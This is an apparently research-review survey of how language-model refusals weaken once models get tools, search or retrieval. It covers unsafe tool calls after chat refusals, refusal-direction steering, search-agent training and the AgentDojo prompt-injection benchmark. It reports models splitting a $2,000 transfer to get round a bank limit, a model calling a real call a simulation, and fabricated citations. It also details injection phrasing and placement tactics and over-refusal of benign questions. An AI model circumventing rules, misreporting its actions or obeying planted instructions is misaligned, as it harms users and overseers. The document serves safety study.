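*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) directly compared the same requests with and without tools. It used 2,304 prompts in sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set had one prompt for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under added pressure, such as a user claiming special authority. Half of the sets were harmful and half benign, so each of the five open models was tested on 384 harmful sets.

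Gupta and colleagues scored the calls with fixed rules. For example, a call broke a rule if it asked for protected health information or left out a required approval. Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat on which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3 14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, or about 289 of 384. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

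The lowest figure was 10%, for Command R 7B. One can also work out from the published rates how often each model made an unsafe call on requests that it had not refused in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, where chat run refused | Unsafe call, where chat run did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
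| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat, so refusals partly carry over. Llama's unsafe rate was roughly half as high on those requests, while Qwen's differed little. The refusal rate in chat is a poor way to compare models, since Qwen and Llama refuse about equally often in chat but differ by a factor of two with tools. A model's reluctance to call tools also matters. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

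Added pressure had surprisingly little effect. It raised the figure from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but left it the same or slightly lower for the other three models. A safety reminder in the system message reduced the gap for all five models, nearly closing it for Gemma (from 25% to 3%) but leaving a large one for Qwen (from 63% to 39%).

The prompts differ in wording between the two conditions, which weakens the design. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name them, as in "use the patient record tool to retrieve a full restricted patient record now". A model might follow the tool prompts more readily because they are precise instructions. Gupta and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of this wording.

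Their scoring can also count an example as an action. In one run, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and wrote that it had only simulated the call. But the log contained a complete call requesting privileged material. Gemma may have written it as an illustration, but software that executes every well-formed call would have retrieved the file.

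Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording better. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, left each one unchanged and varied only the surrounding instructions and tools. The steps from chat to action were:

1. An ordinary chat, with an instruction to answer in prose.
2. The same chat with a system message describing the model as an autonomous agent, but without tools.
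3. The agent message with tools visible, and still an instruction to answer in prose.
4. The agent message with tools visible and an instruction to use them.

Refusals fell between the first step and the last in all eight models, by 15.5 points for Gemma 4 12B and 84.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The agent message alone had little effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, even though the model was supposed to reply in prose. In a version of step 3 that removed the system message's request for tool calls, it accounted for 23% to 62%. These results give some experimental support to Meta's concern about the variety of tools, since a developer who changes the list of tools may also change how readily the model refuses.

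The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the chat and tool conditions were scored differently. In chat, another language model judged whether the reply was a refusal. With tools, a program checked whether the model had called the function that the harmful task required. AgentHarm's tasks also require actions that a model cannot perform in chat, so some refusals there may reflect missing tools rather than an objection to the task. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B declined 39% of the harmless versions of the tasks, and Gemma 4 12B declined 82%. Llama's 84-point drop is especially hard to interpret because it refused 94% of harmful requests in chat but gave no reason for most of those refusals.

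### A transfer limit that a model evades

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) used a simpler rule. Its simulated bank banned transfers above $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same prompts in a plain chat, with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden payments, and with one that blocked them. The prompts were ordinary business requests, some ambiguous, urgent or involving arithmetic.

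One prompt was a request to send $2,000 to another account, described as an internal correction. In chat, the model answered that it could not exceed the limit. With the permissive tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. With the blocking tool, it tried to send the full $2,000 and the software stopped it. No attacker was involved, and the chat answer shows that the model could state the rule it broke when it had the permissive tool.

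With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the transfer rules in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of prompt, and Mistral did so in 0% to 76%. Yu and colleagues contrast this with perfect compliance in chat, but the models had no transfer tool in chat, so they could not have made a forbidden transfer there. It is fairer to compare the tool runs with how often the models gave bad advice in chat. Llama never did, so its behaviour with tools is a real change. Mistral gave bad advice in up to 18% of chat runs for certain prompt types, and for urgent requests its rate was 18% both in chat and with tools.

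Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs on arithmetic prompts but completed them in only 41%, and they credit the difference to enforcement. These percentages come from separate runs, and the 41% comes from the permissive tool, which blocked nothing, so blocking cannot explain the lower figure. The models ran at a setting that should always produce the same output from the same input, yet the first call in the $2,000 example differed between the two tools. Something else must have varied, so the 82% and 41% figures should not be subtracted from each other.

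### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses a request in chat but acts on it with tools may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and acted anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose internal numbers they can read and change.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal direction. At each layer, a model represents its position in the text as a vector. They recorded the vector just before the model began its reply and averaged it over harmful chat prompts (*m*₁) and over benign ones (*m*₀). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

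*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

For any other prompt with vector *v*, the product *r*·*v*, which Gupta and colleagues call the refusal activation, measures how far the prompt lies in that direction. The refusal activation was lower with tools than in chat in all of the five models except Llama.

It also helped predict unsafe calls. The usual measure of such a predictor is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across the five models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, which is good enough to flag runs for review, but software that acted on it alone would make many errors.

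Gupta and colleagues then restored the missing signal to test whether its absence causes unsafe calls, rather than only predicting them. For each tool prompt, they replaced *v* with *v* + (*a* − *r*·*v*)*r*, where *a* is the activation of the matching chat prompt. This changes the vector only along the refusal direction. Qwen had made unsafe calls on about 150 of 300 prompts. The change reversed 24% of these, with the model making no call in 15% and a safe call in only 9%. Llama's unsafe calls fell by 13%, mostly because the model stopped calling, and Gemma's fell by 90%, almost entirely for that reason. Of the calls the altered models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

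A likely reason is that the direction comes from chat, where the main choice is between helping and declining. It can push a model towards declining, but it carries little information about how to help safely, for example by looking up a patient's appointment without retrieving the protected part of the record. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) fits this explanation. It describes an internal vector that controls whether a model starts a tool call. According to the paper, the agent's instructions create a tendency to call, and the content of the request suppresses it.

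Making no tool call is a fine response to a harmful request, but a model that stops calling tools also fails at harmless tasks that need them. When Gupta and colleagues steered Mistral and Llama along the refusal direction strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, the models also stopped making 87% to 90% of benign calls. Weaker steering was more useful in Mistral, where it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without changing benign tool use.

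The name "refusal direction" fits Qwen and Gemma badly. Removing a direction that controls refusal should make a model refuse less. That happened in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but refusals of harmful chat requests rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. In those two models, the direction may track another difference between harmful and benign prompts.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested more directly whether a model with tools still detects harm. They found a direction that separates harmful from benign requests in chat and applied it to the versions with tools, where it still separated them well (AUC 0.76 to 0.91). But at the same level of apparent harm, the models refused less often with tools, and the difference was largest for the requests that looked least harmful. So models with tools seem to recognise harm but require more of it before they refuse.

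Refusals with tools were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both with tools and in chat, then ran an automated search for changes to the text that would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search succeeded against Qwen3 32B on 92% of requests with tools and 8% in chat. Against Gemma 4 12B, it succeeded on 20% with tools and none in chat.

There is also evidence that training on written refusals alone can reduce harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. Harmful calls then fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three still used the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four models became worse at using the tool or stopped using it, so we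 can learn little about refusal from them. This is only a pilot, with one training run per model, but it is evidence against the view that written refusals and tool calls are completely separate.

All of the work on internal mechanisms uses open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Outside researchers cannot inspect the leading closed models in this way. The behavioural gap also appears in closed models, but it is unknown whether it has the same internal cause.

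### When the tools cannot carry out the harm

In all but the web-page experiment, the model could use the tool to do the harmful thing. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They studied models that accept both images and text, and gave them tools to zoom in, label objects, read printed text and run code on the image. For example, a user might show a photograph of a pickpocket at work and ask how to do the same. The tools can't carry out the theft, so the only possible harm is in the written answer.

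Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received nearly 8,000 such requests from three existing test sets. The share of harmful requests that a model did not refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points when tools were available. It rose for every model on every test set, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. These increases are much smaller than most of those in the experiments with action tools, but they come from recent, widely used models.

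Responses changed in both directions when the model had tools. On one test set, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 228 requests with tools that it refused without them, and refused 96 with tools that it answered without them. Some responses would change even if the same test were run twice, so the net change of 132 more requests answered with tools is more informative than either number.

A language model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers, and people agreed with it on 97 of 100 examples. The 3% error rate is as large as the smallest increases, so the errors would matter if they fell mostly on answers with tools or mostly on answers without them. This is possible because the two kinds of answers look different. Among successful refusals, 52% of those with tools opened with a description of the image, while most of those without tools opened with the refusal.

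One explanation Takehi and colleagues tested was that zooming in cuts the harmful part of the picture out of view. They used a fake zoom tool that always returned the original picture. Failure rates were almost identical with the real tool (34.0%) and the fake one (34.2%), so what the zoom tool showed the model was not the main cause. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), an earlier paper by Nawal's group on web pages, reports a related result. With the same page text, eight of nine models gave more harmful answers after a real tool call than when the text arrived in the user's message with tool-output labels, though the difference was at most a third of a point on a five-point scale.

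The instructions also differed, since a model with tools must be told that it has them. With two much shorter prompts, the increase for the five closed models was 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the original prompts, so elaborate instructions do not explain the increase. But the short tool prompt ended "Use tools to answer", while the short prompt without tools ended "Answer questions about images", so the tool prompt may still have pushed the models slightly towards answering.

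Takehi and colleagues looked only at requests that a model had refused without tools. When tools were available but unused, the failure rate was close to zero, and it rose steadily over one, two and three or more tool calls. They suggest that tool results bury the original request. The same pattern would also appear if the cause ran the other way, because only a model that is going to answer needs to keep examining the picture.

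Repeating the request gives somewhat better evidence. After a model had used tools and given its final answer, the researchers discarded that answer, showed the model the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer without further tool calls. The repeated message had no safety warning. Failures fell by 7.6% on average, and every model improved somewhat. This fits the idea of a buried request, but the procedure also gave the model a second try with its tools switched off. Having the model answer again without repeating the request would separate these effects, but Takehi and colleagues do not report such a control.

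Their largest increase came from a commercial product, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which failed to refuse 33.1% of the harmful requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% in its Agentic Vision form, which has tools built in. The other models used tools through the researchers' own software. This difference in call interface could explain the larger increase, as Meta's claim would suggest, but the models and tools also differed. None of the experiments described here tested one model with the same tools through two interfaces, which could separate these causes.

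## Experiments that add search to a model

Search can make a model's answers more harmful, even though it only reads pages and even when nobody has tampered with them. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to track someone's location without their consent. A model without search refuses, but a search agent, which is designed to find and cite sources, may first run a query that returns accounts of court cases. It may then turn those accounts into an informative but unsafe summary.

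Several things in this sequence could weaken a refusal. A model may be more willing to search for something than to explain it. A page may supply details the model lacks, or prompt it to produce details it learned in training. The agent's instructions to retrieve and answer also compete with its training to refuse. The experiments differ mainly in how well they separate these causes. None of them involves hostile instructions hidden in web pages, which are a different problem.

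### A plain model, Wikipedia and the open web

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models in three forms: alone, as an agent that searches Wikipedia, and as an agent that searches the web. (This is a different group from the one behind the bank-transfer experiment.) For the four open models they added a version with its refusal direction removed, which refuses much less. A judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, the mean scores were:

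| Model | Alone | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Alone, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.82 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 2.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.71 | 4.29 | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.44 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 2.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.16 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.59 | 4.10 | 4.06 | – |

Averaged over the five models, the score fell from 4.54 to 3.96 with Wikipedia and 3.81 with the web, while the refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% and 61%, respectively. Most of the decline in both measures came with Wikipedia search alone. On a second set of 200 unsafe prompts, the web agents scored slightly higher than the Wikipedia agents (4.58 against 4.53), so these results give little evidence that wider access is steadily worse.

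Yu and colleagues also conclude that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed. Several of their tests of social bias support this. In the main comparison, the safety scores on the two sets of harmful requests support it only for Mistral's web agents on SafeArena, where the difference is less than 0.1 points. In a further test, a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning also scored slightly lower on SafeArena than the Llama model with its refusals removed (3.54 against 3.61).

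Safety instructions helped somewhat. A system message telling the web agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards raised its average SafeArena score from 3.81 to 4.15, nearly halfway back to the plain models' score. But Qwen's score fell slightly. On 250 harmless prompts, searching made no significant difference to the safety of Llama's answers.

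In a follow-up with Llama, most of the decline appeared with just one query that returned one document. Allowing four rounds of searching with ten documents each had little further effect, as did better queries that tripled the share of relevant documents found. Yu and colleagues infer that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. But the single document came with a tool and new instructions, either of which could have caused the change. Yu and colleagues also never gave the agent a deliberately irrelevant document, though later experiments did.

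### Letting the model decide whether to search

Zhan and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, compared four systems. The base model answered from memory. With simple retrieval, software used the user's request as the query and added the results to the prompt. The search agent wrote its own queries, up to three of them, and could choose not to search. The tuned search agent had extra training to answer trivia questions correctly. All the searches ran on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests, the violation rates were:

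| Model | Base model | Simple retrieval | Search agent | Tuned search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | – |

In their summary, Zhan and colleagues say search agents were up to twice as harmful as the base model, and up to three times as harmful after tuning. For the 7B model, the ratios here are 1.9 and 2.5. Mistral-NeMo's rate rose almost sixfold, but from a very low start, going from about 6 harmful answers to about 35. The 14B model is an exception. Its search agent was no more harmful than the model alone, although simple retrieval roughly doubled its rate.

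Simple retrieval was usually the worst option for the Qwen models, probably because it always adds documents on the harmful topic, while an agent can decline to search for them.

On plainly harmful requests, agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they did not search and the most when at least one of their queries was unsafe. A model that is likely to comply with a request will tend to produce both unsafe queries and harmful answers, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the queries cause the answers. Blocking the queries is a better test. When software skipped every search with an unsafe query, the tuned 7B agent's violation rate fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents instead of skipping searches lowered it to 35.2%. An unsafe query therefore seems to be largely a sign that the model was already going to comply.

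### What training for search does to refusals

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, and if its answer is right, it receives a reward that makes it more likely to repeat what it did. If the reward depends only on correctness, nothing in this training preserves the model's habit of refusing harmful requests.

The evidence on ordinary harmful requests is mixed. Tuning with the PPO training algorithm raised the violation rates of both models in the table above, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that tuning intensifies the risk. But with GRPO, another common algorithm, the tuned 7B agent was less harmful than the untuned one (20.0% against 27.3%), even though its accuracy on the three sets of trivia questions was about ten percentage points higher. Improving a model's search therefore does not necessarily weaken its refusals.

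Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that search training could leave refusals seemingly intact but fragile. In ordinary use, their Qwen and Llama models scored almost the same for refusal before and after search training. When asked about money laundering, the trained Qwen model searched for its legal consequences. Under a simple stress test, however, the trained models issued series of harmful queries, and their query safety scores were up to 69% lower than before search training. A developer who checked only whether the agent still refused would have missed this change. In the stress test, GRPO lowered query safety more than PPO did, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary requests.

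A probable cause is that training rewards queries that closely match the question. Such queries help the model answer trivia questions, but when a request is harmful, they lead it to search for exactly the harmful content requested. Over 200 training steps, trivia accuracy rose while query safety under the stress test fell.

Yang and colleagues could prevent most of this by changing the reward. They found a direction *d* in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful queries from harmless ones, much like the refusal direction described earlier. During training, a frozen copy of the original model computed a vector *h* at the start of each query, and the agent received

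reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − *λ* · max(0, *h*·*d*)

plus a term for correct formatting. The constant *λ* sets the size of the penalty, which applies only when the query points in the harmful direction. Training on harmless questions alone then kept query safety at its original level with little loss of accuracy, and the penalty added about 0.3% to the computation. A random direction gave no benefit. The same stress test served both to find the problem and to grade the repair, so it is unclear how the repaired model would withstand an attack designed around the penalty.

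### Rewarding safe queries as well as safe answers

The SafeSearch method trains on harmful requests directly. Zhan and colleagues mixed 79,168 trivia questions with 12,204 harmful requests, many of which used jailbreaks. For trivia, the agent earned a reward for a correct answer. For harmful requests, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward was

*R* = 0.5 × (*A* + 0.01 × Σ 0.9^(*t*−1) *v*ₜ)

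Here *A* is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and from 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The value *v*ₜ is +1 if the agent's *t*th query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. An agent that makes two safe searches and gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 earns about 1.51. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 1 earns 0.5, and an unsafe query followed by an unsafe answer earns about −0.77. This gives the agent a reason to offer something useful, such as legal context or a safer alternative, instead of only refusing.

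Compared with the agent tuned only for trivia, violation rates for the 7B model trained with PPO fell from 36.3% to 0.2% on StrongREJECT, from 32.4% to 2.2% on a larger set of harmful requests, and from 87.3% to 1.9% on a set of jailbreaks. Accuracy on three trivia sets stayed the same or rose by about two points. The 3B model improved less, and its violation rate on the jailbreaks was still 48.9% after training.

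The reward on queries accounts for only part of the gain. Without it, the 7B model's rate on StrongREJECT was 5.8%, so rewarding the final answer alone removed most of the harm. The remaining difference is still surprisingly large for a term with a weight of 0.01.

The same judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored answers during training and in the final test, so the agent may have partly learned what this judge accepts. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran SafeSearch with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Averaged over the same three sets of requests, the 7B model's violation rate was 20.0%, compared with 45.9% for the base model and 57.8% for the agent tuned only for trivia. The cut relative to the trivia-tuned agent was 65%, which is large but well short of 90%. On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSearch's rate was 24.8%, above the base model's 19.1%. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so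 they had no incentive to get the best results from SafeSearch.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured violation rate. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three widely used safety classifiers on the same answers. On questions about fraud and scams, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers and the Allen Institute's WildGuard flagged 16.2%. Comparisons under one judge are therefore more reliable than any single violation rate.

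### Separating the page from its delivery

Yu and colleagues changed the tool, the text and the instructions together. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (May 2026) pulls these apart with a framework called AgentREVEAL. Its test set, HarmURLBench, pairs 320 harmful behaviours with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics. The researchers chose the page in advance, so the model's own searching could not affect the result. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received the requests in four conditions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a full refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

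| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Pasted text | The page's text in the prompt, then the request | 2.47 |
| Tool delivery | One message asking it to fetch the page and fulfil the request from it | 2.66 |
| Two-step delivery | A message asking it to fetch the page, then a second with the request | 2.44 |

Compared with giving the model no page, delivering the page through a tool raised the mean score by 0.86 points, and pasting in the text raised it by 0.67. So most of the increase came from having the page in context, and the tool call added only 0.19. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with tool delivery.

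In tool delivery and two-step delivery, the model uses the same tool and reads the same page, and only the timing of the request differs. The researchers attribute the difference in harmfulness to a "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards. The second message might instead help by giving the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the ordinary tool request. In six models, this lowered harmfulness by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for two-step delivery, so an extra turn explains about a third of the benefit.

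Two-step delivery did not make the models less useful. On 94 trivia questions per model, with the right page supplied, accuracy averaged 85% with two steps and 68.5% with one. An application could use two-step delivery whenever a user pastes a link, but it would be hard to use for open-ended search, because the agent must know the question before it can write a query.

This experiment compares call interfaces, which the experiments on tools in general did not do. It gives Meta's claim some support, since the way a model receives a page changes how often it complies. But the average effect is small and varies between models. Granite 3.1 8B showed no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3, tested separately with pages that opposed the request, was 0.37 points more harmful with two-step delivery. A developer who separates fetching from answering would therefore have to check that the change helps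 their model.

### Why a warning can raise compliance

The pages in HarmURLBench range from ones that fulfill the harmful request to ones that argue or warn against it. When a tool delivered the page, mean harmfulness was 2.91 for the most enabling pages and 2.25 for pages that opposed the request. Even the lower figure is 25% above the mean of 1.80 with no page.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to edit an encyclopedia article to accuse Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas, with citations that seemed reputable. It refused when it had no retrieved web page. After it fetched a fact-check that debunked the accusation, it wrote the false passage and added citations that were not in the fact-check.

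The model seems to supply most of the harmful material itself. In a sample of such cases from two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the words that named the harmful topic on each page while keeping the warning tone. They estimated the 7B model's probability of refusing from the first token of its answer, which is a rough measure. The estimate was 83% without a page, 18% with the original warning and 65% with the altered one. This suggests that the page's topic weakens the refusal and that the warning does too little to restore it. The measurement used 50 cases per model in which the effect had supposedly occurred, but the paper reports only 26 and 28 such cases in the pools it drew them from, which makes the percentages less certain.

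Pages on subjects unrelated to the request removed the effect. Harmfulness with tool delivery fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the level with no page, even though many of these pages discussed drugs or malware. This contradicts the earlier inference that the content of retrieved text hardly matters. A page apparently has to concern the same subject as the request to make a harmful answer more likely.

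Even a relevant page may have little effect on a model's harmfulness if it does not contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and gave five open models either no documents, documents including the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, or random documents. Every model was most harmful when its documents included the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 83% of the questions with those documents and 16% without any documents. With documents on the topic that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as they were with no documents, or less so. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, and only Qwen was much more harmful.

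Four of the eight models in AgentREVEAL are also Qwen models, and they account for most of the average effect of warning pages. Their mean harmfulness rose by 37%, compared with 12% for the other four, one of which, Gemma 3 12B, became very slightly less harmful. Warnings can clearly make a model more harmful, but the average increase of 25% would probably have been lower with a different selection of models.

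A low harmfulness score can also leave unclear why a model refused. With random documents, the models in RAG-Safety-Bench often declined because the documents did not contain the information. Phi-4, for example, objected to a question about causing fatal car accidents when it had no documents, but when given documents about gardening, it said only that they did not mention the subject. The second kind of refusal offers no protection once a search finds a page that contains the information.

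### Larger and newer models

The effect of search tends to shrink as models grow. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models and found that the gap on SafeArena between the plain model and the Wikipedia agent fell from 1.38 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.35 at 27 billion. But size is not a reliable safeguard. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that refused a harmful request by itself but produced a detailed report when run inside an agent built for long research tasks.

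*Relevance as a Vulnerability* tested six closed or larger models and found that warning pages raised average harmfulness by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures leave out requests for copyrighted text, where the same kind of page made four of the six models much safer. The researchers excluded these requests because the pages discussed copyright enforcement instead of the work requested. That is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but it means the figures cover only some of the harmful requests.

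When the researchers let models decide whether to fetch a page, the rates also varied widely. Qwen 2.5 3B tried to fetch one for 85% of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and o4-mini for 1.4%. A model that rarely fetches pages for harmful requests has little exposure to the effect of relevant ones.

Developers have since replaced all of these closed models, so the results do not show how large the effect is in the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is Takehi and colleagues' experiment with image tools, in which GPT-5.4 and other recent models became slightly less likely to refuse. Those tools examined a picture the user had already supplied, so the result may not apply to search.

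### Whether relevance forces a trade-off

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* concludes that search involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a more relevant page is more useful but also makes a harmful answer more likely. Replacing full pages with summaries eliminated only about a third of the increase in harmfulness in six models. Supplying only the most relevant passages eliminated almost none of it, which is expected if relevance is the cause.

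SafeSearch seems to avoid the trade-off, since its agent became far less harmful and still answered trivia questions as well as before. The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of a search. AgentREVEAL gives the model a page and measures how it responds, whereas SafeSearch's agent can choose not to search, and training made it do so much more often. On StrongREJECT, the 7B agent tuned only for trivia searched in 68.6% of cases and the SafeSearch agent in 4.9%. The SafeSearch agent may not have learned to read a relevant page safely, because it seldom retrieved one for a harmful request. Giving it the pages from HarmURLBench would show whether it had.

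Avoiding those pages doesn't make the agent less useful on harmless questions, provided that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The two are easy to tell apart in these tests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 97% of the harmful requests in HarmURLBench and none of 488 trivia questions. Shen and colleagues also trained a search agent that was less harmful than its base model working alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the agent's violation rate was 14.6%, compared with 19.1% for the base model, and its average trivia accuracy was slightly higher. So for requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, relevance does not force a choice between safety and usefulness.

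The difficulty is that some requests do not reveal their purpose. AgentREVEAL replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, and Llama Guard flagged none of these instructions. When given both the instruction and the page, it flagged 35%. Some of these summaries would be harmless and others would include dangerous details, but the software cannot tell which from the request alone. A developer can make the system stricter about such pages, but it will then also refuse people with good reasons to read them.

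Retrieved text causes unnecessary refusals. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked harmless questions and varied how many of the accompanying passages were harmful. Llama 3 8B's false refusal rate was low when all three passages were harmless and doubled when one was harmful. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven, with the same mix of harmful and harmless ones, added about 20–25% more refusals. A nurse who asks about the signs of an overdose could be refused because many relevant pages describe dangerous doses.

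Trivia questions rarely lead to such pages, so SafeSearch's unchanged accuracy does not rule out more refusals of sensitive but legitimate questions. A better test would use pairs of requests that need the same page, one from someone treating an overdose and one from someone planning to cause one. It would report both the violation rate and the false refusal rate.

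## Benchmarks and contests that attack models through their tools

In the search experiments, web pages that nobody had tampered with weakened refusals. In attack benchmarks, researchers act as an adversary, planting instructions where an outsider could have put them and counting how often the agent follows them. They have done this with banks, shops, office software and computer networks, so the results also show how much the risk varies between tools.

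### How an injection benchmark works

An early benchmark, *InjecAgent* (2024), gives a model a single tool result that contains an attacker's instruction, such as a customer review with a command in it, and records what the model does next. The test takes little compute, but the model never has to plan a task or reach the planted text on its own.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built something closer to real use. They simulated an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, filled them with invented data and gave the agent 74 tools. A typical case runs as follows:

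1. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the appointments on a certain day.
2. The software inserts the attacker's instruction into data that the agent will read on the way, for instance a request to email a security code to a stranger.
3. The agent works until it considers the task finished, choosing its own tool calls.
4. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

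Both checks are ordinary code that inspects the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal within each of its four environments gives 629 security cases. These provide less evidence than 629 independent tests would, because an agent that has learned to resist one goal will probably resist it in most of its pairings. A later version has over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

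Besides the attack success rate, Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. These figures serve the same purpose as a false refusal rate, and also reveal attacks that merely stop the agent from working. For most of the models they tested, the share was 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

### From 2024 scores to current ones

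In 2024, the most effective single attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. It presented the attacker's goal as an important task to do first and addressed the user and the model by name. The success rate fell to about 23% when the attack used the wrong name for the user. Picking the best of four wordings for each case raised the original rate by about 10 percentage points.

The results also depended on the application. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One attack goal in the travel environment never succeeded. It required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two. Instructions worked best near the end of a tool result, where they succeeded up to 70% of the time.

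Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models, some of them much newer. GPT-5.4 resisted the planted instruction in all 403 cases when it arrived in a tool result. But they also put exactly the same text in the tool's description, with the same tasks and success checks. The average success rates across the four environments were very different:

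| Model | Attack in tool result | Same attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 5% |
| Mistral Large | 62% | 54% |

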